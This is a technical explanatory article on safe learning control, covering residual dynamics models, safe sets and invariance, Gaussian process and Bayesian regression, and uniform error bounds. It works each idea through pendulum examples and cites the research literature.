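# Bayesian and robust regression for safe learning control, and the limits of statistical safety guarantees

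## What a learned controller is, and what safety means for it

Safe learning control is the part of control engineering that deals with machines that learn from data how they move and must stay within set limits while doing so. Examples are a drone that learns how the air pushes back on it near the ground and a car that adapts to a wet road. The field combines two older fields, control theory and machine learning. Control theory proves things about a machine's behaviour from a mathematical model, and the proofs are only as good as the model. Machine learning finds patterns in data and usually proves very little about them. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, describe the task as letting a robot do its job within a set of safety constraints despite uncertainty about its mechanics, sensors and surroundings. A common approach is to fit a function to data with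 a regression method that gives a bound on its error as well as a prediction, and then to plan for the worst case within that bound.

### A pendulum in the wind

An inverted pendulum is a rod that stands on a pivot with its weight at the top, like a broom balanced on a palm. A motor at the pivot can twist it either way. In *Robust Regression for Safe Exploration in Control*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2019) simulate one in a wind that the controller has no model of. They require the rod's angle from the vertical to stay below 1.5 radians (about 86 degrees), just short of horizontal.

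The state of the pendulum is the set of numbers that, together with the motor's action, determines what happens next. These numbers are the angle and the angular velocity. The angle alone is not enough, because a rod that leans by 0.2 radians and is swinging upright will move differently from one that leans as far and is falling. The control input is the motor's torque. A policy, or controller, is the rule that chooses the control input from the state. "Push back with 20 newton-metres for every radian of lean" is a crude policy, and a neural network with thousands of parameters can also be one. Engineers call this feedback, because the policy reads the state at every step and corrects for whatever has happened since the last.

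The dynamics are the rule that gives the next state from the current state and the control input. A digital controller acts in steps, often fifty or more per second, so the next state is usually a fraction of a second away.

### The part the engineer does not know

Engineers seldom start from nothing. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, write the dynamics as a sum:

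x(t+1) = h(x(t), u(t)) + g(x(t), u(t))

Here x is the state, u the control input and t the time step. The function h is the known model, typically derived from physics. The function g is the residual, the part of the dynamics that h leaves out and regression has to learn. Researchers have kept this split for a decade, and Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) use it in their tutorial on the field, *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*.

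For a pendulum with a 1-kilogram mass at the end of a 1-metre rod, Newton's laws imply that the angular acceleration equals 9.8 times the sine of the angle, plus the motor torque, plus the wind torque. The first two terms go into the known model h, and the third goes into the residual g. In practice, g also includes the engineer's modelling errors. In a pendulum simulation by Berkenkamp and colleagues, the known model had too low a mass and no friction, and the regression had to correct both errors.

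Learning g alone takes less data than learning the whole dynamics because physics already accounts for most of what the measurements show. The same percentage error is then a smaller error in torque. At 1 radian, gravity exerts a torque of about 8.2 newton-metres on this pendulum, so a learner that has to estimate gravity from measurements and is wrong by 20 per cent is off by 1.6 newton-metres. If the wind contributes 0.5 newton-metres, a learner that has to estimate only the wind and is also wrong by 20 per cent is off by 0.1.

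Liu and colleagues present this as an intuition, not a theorem, but experiments mostly support it. In *Residual Model Learning for Microrobot Control*, Gruenstein, Chen and colleagues (2021) modelled a four-legged robot 4.5 centimetres long, using 12 seconds of data from a detailed simulation of it. A rigid-body simulator already handled the contact between feet and floor, so the network had to learn only the effects of the robot's flexible joints. In *ActivePusher*, Zhong, Golestaneh and Chamzas (2025) had a real robot arm push household objects across a table. When there were few pushes to learn from, networks that corrected a physics model predicted clearly better than plain networks. The paper also reports matching a plain network with 55 per cent of its data, though that saving partly reflects the choice of informative pushes.

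In *NanoBench* (2026), a benchmark built on flights of very small drones, physics plus a learned residual had a cumulative position error of 4.41 metres, against 5.68 and 5.92 for two networks without the physics. The physics model alone was the most accurate for a single step ahead, but became very inaccurate after about fifteen. So the gain from combining them is real but not enormous, and it depends on a decent h, because a known model with complicated errors leaves a complicated residual.

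### Being safe and staying safe

The safe set is the set of states that count as acceptable, though some methods use a set of acceptable controller settings instead. For the pendulum, it contains every state with an angle below 1.5 radians, whatever the angular velocity. A controller is not necessarily safe just because the present state is in the safe set.

An action can break no rule now and still lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats this as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. For example, a car travelling at 30 metres a second, with brakes that can slow it by 7.5 metres a second every second, needs 60 metres to stop. If a fallen tree blocks the whole road 50 metres ahead, no policy can prevent the crash, even though the car is still on the road and has not hit anything.

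The pendulum raises the same problem as the fallen tree. Suppose its motor can deliver at most 5 newton-metres. Gravity exceeds that when the sine of the angle is greater than 5/9.8, or beyond about 0.54 radians. A pendulum at rest beyond that angle falls even with the motor at full power, although it may still be nearly a radian short of the 1.5 limit. If a wind also pushes outward with 1 newton-metre, the angle beyond which the pendulum can't recover from rest drops to 0.42 radians. An error about the wind therefore leads to errors both in predicting the pendulum's motion and in judging which states it can recover from.

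Forward invariance rules out such traps. A set of states is forward invariant under a given policy if every trajectory that starts in the set stays in it. A machine that starts in a forward-invariant subset of the safe set therefore never leaves the safe set. Forward invariance is defined for one fixed policy, whereas a set is control invariant if, from every state in it, some input signal keeps the system inside.

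Papers use safety terms differently, which can mislead readers. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, call the acceptable states the "constraint set" and reserve "safe set" for a part of it that the system can be kept inside. Their example is a small car on a race track, whose state consists of its two position coordinates, heading, speed and turning rate. Whether the car can recover from a given position depends on its heading, speed and turning rate, so they draw the recoverable region separately for different speeds. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) defines a system as safe with respect to a set if that set is forward invariant, meaning that a system that starts in the set stays in it. Finding such a set for a real machine requires other tools, such as Lyapunov functions, which are energy-like quantities that decrease along every trajectory.

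### Lipschitz constants and failure probabilities

A safety proof has to cover states that the machine has not visited, where there are no measurements. It therefore needs a way to extend the existing measurements to those states. Often this is a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast a function can change as its input changes. Suppose the wind torque has a Lipschitz constant of 2 newton-metres per radian, and an exact measurement at 0.5 radians gives 0.3 newton-metres. At 0.6 radians and the same angular velocity, the torque must then lie between 0.1 and 0.5 newton-metres. At 1.0 radian it can lie anywhere from −0.7 to 1.3, a range too wide to be much use when the motor can supply only 5 newton-metres.

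Berkenkamp and colleagues explain why some assumption of this kind is necessary. In a system that can jump, the slightest change of policy may produce completely different behaviour, and no amount of data from one state would help predict behaviour in neighbouring states. An engineer still has to choose the constant, and setting it too low makes the intervals too narrow.

The second number is the failure probability, δ (delta), which is a limit, set in advance, on the chance that a guarantee does not hold. With δ = 0.05, the guarantee holds with a probability of at least 95 per cent. If it does not hold, the machine may not crash, but there is no proof that it is safe.

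The strength of a safety guarantee depends on whether its probability covers the whole run or each step separately. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, call a system δ-safe if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it stays within all its limits at every time step for as long as it runs. Many other methods bound the probability of a violation separately for each step, which is a far weaker guarantee. For example, a pendulum controlled at fifty steps a second goes through 1,000 steps in 20 seconds. If each step has a 0.1 per cent chance of a violation and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one violation in that time is 63 per cent.

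Brunke and colleagues sort safety requirements into three levels. Hard constraints must always hold, and probabilistic constraints must hold with a stated probability. Violating a soft constraint only adds a penalty to the quantity the controller minimises, so the controller tends to respect it. Regression from noisy data can generally support probabilistic constraints at best, because there is always some chance that the measurements were unrepresentative.

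### From data to a permitted action

With these terms in place, the argument that links regression to safety is short.

1. Data from the machine give a prediction of the residual, with a bound on the error of that prediction.
2. The known model, the prediction and the bound together give a region in which the true system must move.
3. If that region lies inside the safe set, the controller may take the action. Otherwise it has to pick a different one.

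Liu and colleagues apply this to whole manoeuvres of the pendulum. The controller has a pool of target motions in which the rod swings with an amplitude of up to 1 radian. Around each target motion, the algorithm draws a tube wide enough to contain the true motion for any wind that the error bound allows. If the tube extends 0.8 radians to either side, a swing of 0.6 radians passes the test because the worst case reaches 1.4, but a swing of 1 radian fails because the worst case reaches 1.8. The pendulum performs the smaller swing and records data about the wind, which improves the regression and narrows the tube. Once the tube extends only 0.4 radians, the full swing passes as well. (These widths are illustrative.) In the simulations, the algorithm moved from small swings to larger ones in this way, and the pendulum stayed within its limit.

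In the third step, checking a region that covers only the next instant is not enough. As with the fallen tree, that region can lie inside the safe set even when the machine can no longer avoid an accident. One remedy is to check a whole manoeuvre. Koller and colleagues instead require the controller to have a plan, before each action, that returns the system even in the worst case to a small region where a simple backup controller can keep it safe. For a car, that region might be the middle of the lane, and the backup controller might simply keep the car there.

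Steps two and three are deductions. They can be slow to compute or too cautious to be useful, but if the bound in step one is right, a correct calculation cannot lead the machine out of the safe set. If the bound is wrong, the same calculation will classify a dangerous action as safe without warning. Most of the difficulty is therefore in step one. Koller and colleagues write that the kind of bounds they need are in general impossible for arbitrary functions, so every method has to start with an assumption about the residual before using any data, for example that it is smooth or that it resembles functions that are likely under a particular statistical model.

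### During learning and afterwards

Brunke and colleagues ask for guarantees both on a finished controller and on one that is still learning. A finished controller's policy no longer changes, so engineers can examine it in simulation or on a test bench for as long as they like before it is used near people. A certifying authority will care mostly about this stage. A controller that is still learning changes its policy between runs, and every policy along the way acts on the real machine. Reinforcement learning, in which a system improves its policy by trying actions and scoring the results, is expected to produce a good policy only in the long run, and the intermediate ones may be terrible.

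Trial and error is unacceptable on physical machines because errors can cause physical damage. Berkenkamp and colleagues remark that random experiments by a self-driving car would almost certainly end in a crash. Physical machines also can't run many trials. Methods that learn without any model can need millions of samples, while a drone's battery runs out within minutes.

Learning also pushes a controller towards the states where its predictions are worst, because those states provide the data it most needs. Liu and colleagues give the example of a drone that has to land fast. The standard model misses some effects of the air close to the ground, and the drone can learn these effects at high speed only by descending at high speed with the model it has so far. Controllers usually start where the model is already reliable. Berkenkamp and colleagues assume an initial policy that is safe in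 some small region, from which the controller works outward. An engineer can often design this policy from the model h alone, because most models are accurate near the point for which they were built.

Real machines already learn this way without a proof. In *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World*, Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2026) let a drone learn its residual in flight, and its top speed rose from 2.0 to 7.3 metres a second in about 100 seconds of flying. When the system predicts that the drone will stray too far from its path, it uses a penalty to slow the planned motion, which Brunke and colleagues would class as a soft constraint. Ren and colleagues note that the drone gathers data only while it flies stably, so the residual model remains poor near the limits of what the drone can do.

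## Gaussian process regression and the uncertainty it reports

Every error bound needs an assumption about the residual. In Bayesian regression, this assumption is a probability distribution called the prior, which describes how plausible each possible residual is before any measurement. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data to give a second distribution, the posterior. The centre of the posterior is the prediction, and its spread measures the uncertainty.

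### A line with an uncertain slope

Suppose an engineer knows that the wind torque on the pendulum is proportional to the angle x, but does not know the factor. The residual is then a line through zero, g(x) = wx, with one unknown weight w. The engineer's prior for w is a normal (or Gaussian) distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean 0 and variance v₀. Each measurement yᵢ, taken at an angle xᵢ, equals the true torque plus random noise with variance s². The posterior for w is then also a normal distribution, with variance v and mean m:

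1/v = 1/v₀ + (x₁² + … + x_N²)/s²

m = v (x₁y₁ + … + x_N y_N)/s²

*Regression*, a chapter of the standard textbook *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006), derives the formulas for any number of weights. Precision is the inverse of variance, so the first formula adds the precision of each measurement to that of the prior. A measurement adds more precision if it has little noise or is taken at a large angle, where the slope has more effect on the torque.

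Suppose v₀ = 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 newton-metres, so s² = 0.01. A single measurement gives 0.3 newton-metres at 0.5 radians. Then 1/v = 1 + 0.25/0.01 = 26, so w has a standard deviation of about 0.20 and a mean of about 0.58. The mean is slightly below 0.6, the torque divided by the angle, because the prior pulls the estimate towards zero.

At 1 radian, the predicted torque is therefore 0.58 newton-metres. Two standard deviations to either side, which cover about 95 per cent of a normal distribution, give a range from 0.19 to 0.97. The Lipschitz constant of 2 allowed anything from −0.7 to 1.3, even with an exact measurement. The Bayesian range is narrower because it rests on a much stronger assumption, that the torque follows a straight line. If it does not, there is no reason to expect the torque to lie in that range.

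### A prior over functions

An engineer can fit a curve instead of a straight line by using functions of the angle, called features, such as its square or its sine, and giving each its own weight. The mathematics stays the same because the prediction is still a weighted sum, but the engineer has to choose the features.

A Gaussian process avoids that choice by putting the prior on the function itself. Rasmussen and Williams define it as a collection of random variables, any finite number of which have a joint Gaussian distribution. Here the random variables are the values of the residual at different inputs. Before any measurement, the torques at 0.5 and 0.6 radians are both uncertain, and the more strongly they are correlated, the more a measurement of one reduces the uncertainty about the other.

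The kernel k(x, x′) sets the covariance between the values at any two inputs x and x′. The most common choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

k(x, x′) = a² exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²))

The prior variance a² sets how much the function tends to differ from its prior mean, which is usually zero. The length scale ℓ is roughly how far the input has to move before the function can change much. Function values at inputs one length scale apart have a correlation of 0.61, which falls to 0.14 at two length scales and 0.01 at three. Rasmussen and Williams show that regression with this kernel is equivalent to Bayesian linear regression with infinitely many features. The straight line through zero is also a Gaussian process, with the kernel v₀xx′.

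### The posterior mean and standard deviation

After N measurements, the posterior at an input x is a normal distribution with this mean and variance:

μ(x) = cᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − cᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ c

For a machine, x is the state and the control input together. The column y holds the N measured residuals, each the observed next state minus the known model h's prediction. The column c holds the kernel values between x and each of the N measured inputs, and K is the N-by-N matrix of kernel values between every pair of measured inputs. I is the identity matrix, with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so s²I adds the noise variance to the variance of each measurement. The superscript T turns a column into a row, and −1 denotes a matrix inverse.

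The posterior mean μ(x) is a weighted sum of the measurements, usually with the most weight on those close to x. The posterior variance σ²(x) is the prior variance k(x, x) minus the amount explained by the measurements. The matrix K accounts for overlap between measurements, so two at almost the same input add little more information than one.

### One observation, worked by hand

Take a prior variance of 1, a length scale of 1, a noise variance of 0.01 and one observation of 0.5 at x = 0. K is then the single number 1, and K + s² is 1.01. At x = 0.5:

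- c = exp(−0.5²/2) = 0.88
- mean = 0.88 × 0.5 / 1.01 = 0.44
- variance = 1 − 0.88² / 1.01 = 0.23, so the standard deviation is 0.48

The same calculation for other inputs, and for a shorter length scale, gives:

| Length scale | Input x | c | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.99 |
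| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.99 |

With the length scale of 1, the posterior at x = 2 is nearly the same as the prior, because that input is two length scales from the observation. With the length scale of 0.25, the same is true at x = 0.5. Shortening the length scale from 1 to 0.25 therefore doubles the standard deviation at x = 0.5 with the same data.

Now suppose the observation had been 5 instead of 0.5. With the length scale of 1, the mean at x = 0.5 rises to 4.4, but the standard deviation is still 0.48. An observation that far from zero has a probability of less than one in a million under this prior, so an engineer who saw it would start to doubt the kernel. The standard deviation doesn't reflect that doubt because y does not appear in the formula for the variance. Rasmussen and Williams point out that this is a general property of the Gaussian distribution. With fixed kernel settings,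 the reported uncertainty depends on where the measurements were taken, not on their values.

Engineers usually choose the prior variance, length scale and noise variance that make the observed values most probable, a method called maximising the marginal likelihood. The observed values then affect the uncertainty, but only through these few settings. Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control*, warn that the search for the best settings can get stuck in a poor solution that depends on its starting point. Controllers also often stop adjusting the settings once they start to explore. In a pendulum simulation by Jagdt, Menn and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features*, the controller fitted the settings once, on an initial set of safe data, and then kept them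 fixed. So the kernel largely determines the uncertainty, and a wrong kernel can make a model confident in wrong predictions.

### Missing data and noise

The posterior standard deviation measures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and shrinks with more measurements. The noise variance s² describes randomness that more measurements don't reduce, such as gusts of wind or sensor errors. Because σ²(x) covers only the underlying function, predicting the next noisy measurement requires adding s², which in the example raises the variance at x = 0.5 from 0.23 to 0.24. A controller has to allow for gusts in the same way because, unlike sensor errors, they move the pendulum.

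More data reduce the uncertainty much only if they come from the right place. In the example with the length scale of 1, a hundred measurements at x = 0 would lower the standard deviation at x = 0.5 only from 0.48 to 0.47. One additional measurement at x = 1 would lower it to 0.19.

The kernel also affects how much of the variation in the data a model attributes to the function and how much to noise. Rasmussen and Williams generated data from a Gaussian process with a length scale of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, then fixed the length scale at wrong values and fitted the other settings. With a length scale of 0.3, the estimated noise standard deviation fell to 0.00005, so the fitted function followed nearly every random fluctuation. With a length scale of 3, it rose to 0.89, and the model treated much of the real variation as noise. The marginal likelihood clearly favoured the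 correct settings, but the data came from a Gaussian process with that type of kernel, which cannot be assumed for measurements from a real machine.

### Why control engineers took them up

Gaussian processes work well with little data and need little design work. Scampicchio and colleagues give these as main reasons why the method is popular in control. Its predictive uncertainty also has an explicit formula, which a controller can use directly in its constraints.

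In a simulation by Schoellig and colleagues, a car crosses hilly ground with a speed limit of 0.6, and a Gaussian process learns the shape of the ground from noisy height measurements. The controller keeps the predicted speed below the limit by a margin of β standard deviations. The car broke the limit when β was 0, and raising β to 2 largely eliminated the violations but made the car less efficient at its task. The car regained some efficiency, without violations, once the model had data from a stretch of ground it previously had no data on.

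Gaussian processes can also be more accurate than a physics-based model. Rasmussen and Williams compared several methods of predicting the torque at one joint of a seven-joint robot arm from the positions, velocities and accelerations of all seven joints. The arm is hydraulic, light and somewhat flexible, so it violates the assumptions of the usual rigid-body model. That model's mean squared error was 10.4 per cent of the variance in the torque, compared with 7.5 per cent for linear regression and 1.1 per cent for an approximate Gaussian process.

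### What they cost

The Gaussian process for the robot arm was approximate because the training set had 44,484 measurements. Exact regression on N measurements has to factorise the matrix K + s²I, which takes time proportional to N³, so twice the data take eight times as long. A drone that records fifty measurements a second collects 44,484 of them in about fifteen minutes, and the matrix then fills 16 gigabytes in double precision. A modern computer can factorise such a matrix, but not within the 20 milliseconds between control steps. Adding a single measurement to an existing factorisation takes only about N² operations, but any change to the kernel settings requires a new factorisation.

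The number of measurements needed to cover the input space also grows exponentially with the number of inputs, because each measurement is informative only within a length scale or two. If each input ranges over ten length scales, one measurement per length scale means 10 measurements for one input, 100 for two and 10²¹ for the 21 inputs of the robot arm. The regression still worked on the arm because the training and test data came from the same dataset, and so from similar movements. For very different movements, the posterior returns to the prior, and a cautious controller will avoid them.

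The formulas also predict only one number, but the residual usually has several components. The usual solution is to fit a separate Gaussian process to each component, which ignores any correlation between them. Scampicchio and colleagues describe kernels that include these correlations, but the kernels take more computation and have many more settings to tune, and control engineers seldom use them.

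### Cheaper approximations

The crudest way to save time is to discard data. Sparse approximations summarise all the data in a few representative points, and a third approach divides the data among many small Gaussian processes. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming Generated Gaussian Process Experts for Online Learning and Control*, take this third approach for data that arrive continuously. Each small process has a limited capacity, and the algorithm starts a new one when no existing process can take the next measurement. They note that sparse approximations typically lose guarantees on the prediction error, which is a serious drawback for safe control.

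Another option is to return to Bayesian linear regression with a fixed set of M features. Computing time then grows only linearly with the number of data points, and the matrix to factorise stays M by M however long the machine runs. Predictions also improve if the features are right. In another test by Schoellig and colleagues, where the true shape of the ground was a cosine wave, regression on matching periodic features predicted it well even across a gap in the data. A Gaussian process without that knowledge had wide error bands there. With the wrong features, the regression was overconfident.

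Jagdt and colleagues approximate the squared-exponential kernel using sines and cosines whose frequencies lie on a regular grid. They prove an error bound that holds at all inputs at once, with an extra term for the omitted frequencies. In their pendulum simulation, the controller explored about as well as one with a full Gaussian process, and its computing time hardly depended on the number of data points. However, the simulation had only three inputs, and the number of frequencies on the grid grows quickly with each added input.

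Jagdt and colleagues also write that no earlier fast approximation had a bound of this kind. That seems too sweeping, since Scampicchio and colleagues describe a combination of local Gaussian processes that keeps the guarantees of a full Gaussian process. The bound for the local processes assumes that the true function is a random draw from the prior, while Jagdt and colleagues assume a fixed function with a known limit on its complexity.

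### Neural networks with uncertainty

Features can also come from a neural network. In a Bayesian last layer, engineers train a network in the usual way and then treat only the final layer's weights as uncertain, which amounts to Bayesian linear regression on the outputs of the previous layer. *Multi-stage model predictive control for slug flow crystallizers using uncertainty-aware surrogate models* (2025) applies such networks to the control of a chemical process.

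Boca de Giuli, La Bella and colleagues (2026) control a simulated district heating system with a Bayesian recurrent neural network in *Goal-oriented safe active learning for predictive control using Bayesian recurrent neural networks*. The controller updates the network's final layer after each measurement without storing earlier ones. They prove an error bound that holds at every time step with probability at least 1 − δ, assuming that the earlier layers are exactly right and that the true final-layer weights lie within a known distance of the initial guess. The first assumption is strong, because the earlier layers contain everything the network has learned about how the system evolves. The bound covers only errors in how the final layer combines the features those layers produce.

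A full Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over every weight. Boca de Giuli and colleagues call both training and prediction with such networks typically intractable, so researchers approximate them. The Laplace approximation fits a normal distribution around the trained weights. Variational inference searches for the best match within a simpler family of distributions, and Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of the network and measures how much the predictions vary. A simpler method is to train an ensemble of several networks from different random starting points and use how much their predictions differ as the uncertainty. A randomly initialised network also becomes a Gaussian process as its layers become infinitely wide.

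In *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026) describe ensembles as the gold standard for performance, but say they require a prohibitive amount of computation. They compared a Bayesian last layer, which other researchers had argued misses uncertainty from the earlier layers, with a method that approximates the effect of uncertainty in all the weights. The two methods performed equally well across regression, classification and language tasks, often close to ensembles, and the last layer took much less time and memory.

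This is good evidence that the last layer is enough for a useful estimate of uncertainty. It does not justify the assumption of perfect features in the proof by Boca de Giuli and colleagues, because two methods can agree and both be too confident. The networks in an ensemble can likewise all make the same mistake, so they may disagree little even when the error is large. Ensembles, dropout and the other approximations for full networks do not by themselves provide a bound on prediction error like those for Gaussian processes and fixed features. Schoellig and colleagues still consider reliable uncertainty estimation for neural networks a difficult problem in the field.

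## Error bounds that hold for every state at once

If the prior is right, the true residual at any one input has a 95 per cent chance of lying within about two posterior standard deviations of the posterior mean. But a controller relies on the model at many inputs, and the chance of at least one error grows with the number of inputs, just as it does with the number of time steps. If the errors at 20 inputs are nearly independent, the chance that all 20 intervals contain the true residual is only about 36 per cent.

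Planning makes this worse. A planner compares many possible actions and picks one with a good predicted outcome. Actions whose danger the model underestimates look better than they are, so the planner tends to pick them, and the interval for the chosen action can be wrong far more than 5 per cent of the time.

Safe control therefore needs a uniform error bound, a limit on the prediction error that holds at all inputs at once. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, state the requirement as:

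P( |f(x) − μₜ(x)| ≤ βₜ σₜ(x) for all x and all t ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here f is the unknown function, which for a machine is one component of the residual, and t is the number of measurements so far. The scaling factor β is the number of posterior standard deviations the bound allows. It must be large enough for the bound to hold at every t, because the controller uses the model after each measurement and an error at any point can cause an accident.

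An error bound holds for every state at once only if "for all x" is inside the probability statement. In *Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise*, Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025) prove a bound for each input separately and extend it to a region by using the largest width in that region. They call the result uniform, but their formula puts "for all x" after the probability statement, so the chances of error at different inputs can still add up. Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026) also class this bound as non-uniform in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*.

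### Random functions or random noise

The probability can be read in a Bayesian or a frequentist way. In the Bayesian reading, the function is a random draw from the prior, and the interval is a credible interval, which contains the function with the stated probability given the data. In the frequentist reading, the function is fixed but unknown, only the noise is random, and the interval is a confidence interval. If an engineer repeated the experiment many times in the same wind with fresh noise, the resulting intervals would contain the true function in at least the stated share of the repetitions.

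The two can differ widely. For example, the wind torque at a single state might have a prior mean of 0 and a prior standard deviation of 1 newton-metre, and be measured once with noise of the same standard deviation. The posterior mean is then half the measured value, and the 95 per cent credible interval extends 1.39 newton-metres to either side. If the true torque is 0, the interval contains it in 99.4 per cent of repetitions. If the true torque is 3, the figure is 41 per cent, and if it is 4, only 11 per cent. The average over torques drawn from the prior is exactly 95 per cent. But an engineer usually has one machine in one wind, and if that wind is unlikely under the prior, the interval may contain the true torque much less often than 95 per cent of the time.

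In *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026) describe frequentist guarantees as worst-case and Bayesian ones as marginal. A worst-case guarantee holds for every function in a stated class, even unusual ones.

Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, proved uniform bounds of both kinds while studying search rather than safety. Their algorithm looks for the maximum of an unknown function, such as the warmest spot in a building, by measuring wherever the posterior mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation is highest.

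For a finite set of inputs, their Bayesian proof takes only a few lines. The chance that a normal variable lies more than c standard deviations from its mean is at most exp(−c²/2). The chance of at least one such deviation among many inputs and times is at most the sum of the individual chances (the union bound), so each must be small enough to keep the sum below δ. With δ = 0.05 and 1,000 inputs, c must be 4.5 at a single time. Covering all times requires dividing δ into ever smaller portions, and by the thousandth measurement c is 7.0.

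The Bayesian reading takes the observed data as given, so it does not matter that the algorithm chose its inputs in response to earlier data. A frequentist proof has to account for this choice, because it can stop errors from averaging out as they would with inputs fixed in advance. For example, if a gust makes a harmless region look dangerous, the controller stays away and never collects the measurements that would correct the mistake.

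### The RKHS norm

No error bound can hold for arbitrary functions, so a frequentist bound applies only to a restricted class, usually the functions whose RKHS norm is at most a known number B.

Every kernel has its own RKHS. To build a function in it, take copies of the kernel centred on inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, multiply each by a number αᵢ, and add them up:

f(x) = α₁ k(x, x₁) + α₂ k(x, x₂) + …

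The squared norm of f is the sum of αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs i and j, including i = j. The RKHS also contains the limits of sums like f. With a squared-exponential kernel of prior variance 1, a single bump of height 3 has a norm of 3.

Fast changes raise the norm much more than height does. Suppose the wind torque is +1 at one angle and −1 at another. The smallest norm that a function through both values can have depends on how close together the angles are:

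| Distance between the angles, in length scales | Smallest possible RKHS norm |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 4.1 |
| 0.1 | 20 |

The norm can therefore be interpreted only together with the kernel. Shortening the length scale to a tenth would turn the last row into the second and lower the norm from 20 to 2.3. *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits* (Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017) gives the general rule that the values at two inputs can differ by at most the norm times a distance that depends only on the kernel. A limit on the norm thus limits how fast the function can change.

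With the usual kernels, a random draw from a Gaussian process has infinite norm with probability 1. *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche, 2021) gives a formula for the norm that helps to explain why. The formula breaks the function into infinitely many features and adds up each squared coefficient divided by its prior variance. In a random draw, each term averages 1, so the sum diverges. Functions that satisfy the Bayesian assumption therefore violate the frequentist one, and Srinivas and colleagues note that neither of their results covers the other.

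### From a factor of thousands to a usable one

For a fixed function with a norm of at most B, Srinivas and colleagues obtained this scaling factor:

β = √( 2B² + 300 γₜ ln³(t/δ) )

In the paper's notation, B is the limit on the squared norm and β is the square of the factor. The term γₜ is the maximum information gain, the most that any t measurements could reveal about the function. It equals the largest possible value of ½ ln det(I + K/λ), where det is the determinant, K is the matrix of kernel values between measured inputs, and λ is the noise variance used in the regression, previously written s². With B = 10, δ = 0.01, 100 measurements and an information gain of 15, β is about 1,900. Such a factor is fine for proving how a search behaves in the long run, but it is so large that a controller using it would never move.

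Chowdhury and Gopalan removed the factor of 300 and the cubed logarithm:

β = B + R √( 2(γₜ₋₁ + 1 + ln(1/δ)) )

The noise has to be sub-Gaussian with parameter R, which roughly means that extreme values are no more likely than under a normal distribution with standard deviation R. Noise that always stays between −R and R qualifies.

Two drawbacks remained. The information gain is computed for the most informative data the controller could have collected, rather than for the data it has. The theorem also requires λ to be at least 1, even if the real noise is much smaller, which inflates the posterior standard deviation. In the one-observation example of the previous section, setting λ to 1 instead of 0.01 would raise the standard deviation at the measured input from 0.10 to 0.71.

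In 2021, Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe replaced the information gain with the determinant for the actual data. Fiedler and colleagues later pointed out that a doctoral thesis by Abbasi-Yadkori, published in 2012, already implied a bound that is at least as good. Few people in machine learning had used it, and *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB* (2023) rediscovered it. The result is a formula that a computer can evaluate directly:

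β = B + (R/√λ) √( ln det(I + K/λ) − 2 ln δ )

For λ below 1, the 2021 formula is identical. Fiedler and colleagues print the thesis version without the square root on the determinant, which doubles the ln det term. This is a misprint, since the square root appears in the thesis's theorem and in the next line of their own derivation. It is harmless for safety because it only makes β larger.

The first term, B, accounts for the complexity of the function. R/√λ is the ratio of the real noise to the noise the regression assumes, and −2 ln δ grows as the allowed failure probability δ shrinks. The determinant measures how much information the data contain. With a prior variance of 1 and λ = 0.01, a hundred measurements at the same input give ln det = 9.2, while a hundred at widely separated inputs give 462. So β grows as data come in, but σ(x) usually shrinks faster near the measurements.

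### Why the bound holds

The proof has four steps.

1. The posterior mean is a weighted sum of the measurements, and each measurement is a true value plus noise. The prediction error therefore has two parts: the error that would remain without noise, and a weighted sum of the noise values.
2. The noise-free part is at most B σ(x). In an RKHS, the value of f at any input is an inner product of f with a copy of the kernel, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits an inner product to the product of the two norms.
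3. The same inequality limits the noise part to σ(x)/√λ times a number Z, which measures the accumulated noise. Z does not depend on x, so a single limit on Z covers every input at once.
4. To limit Z at all times, imagine a gambler who starts with one coin and bets on each noise value before it occurs. The odds are fair or slightly unfavourable, so the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/δ coins is at most δ. If the gambler spreads the coin over a normal distribution of betting strategies, the wealth after t measurements is exp(Z²/2R²) divided by √det(I + K/λ). As long as this is below 1/δ, Z is below R √( ln det(I + K/λ) − 2 ln δ ).

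Adding the two parts gives the formula for β. The fourth step also allows the controller to choose each input in response to earlier data, just as the gambler may decide on each bet after seeing all previous results.

### A worked value of β

Take B = 10, R = 0.1, λ = 0.01, δ = 0.01 and ln det = 30, which is slightly more than a hundred measurements at each of three widely separated inputs would give. Then R/√λ = 1 and −2 ln δ = 9.2, so the square root is √39.2 = 6.3 and β is 16.3. (The misprinted formula gives 18.3.)

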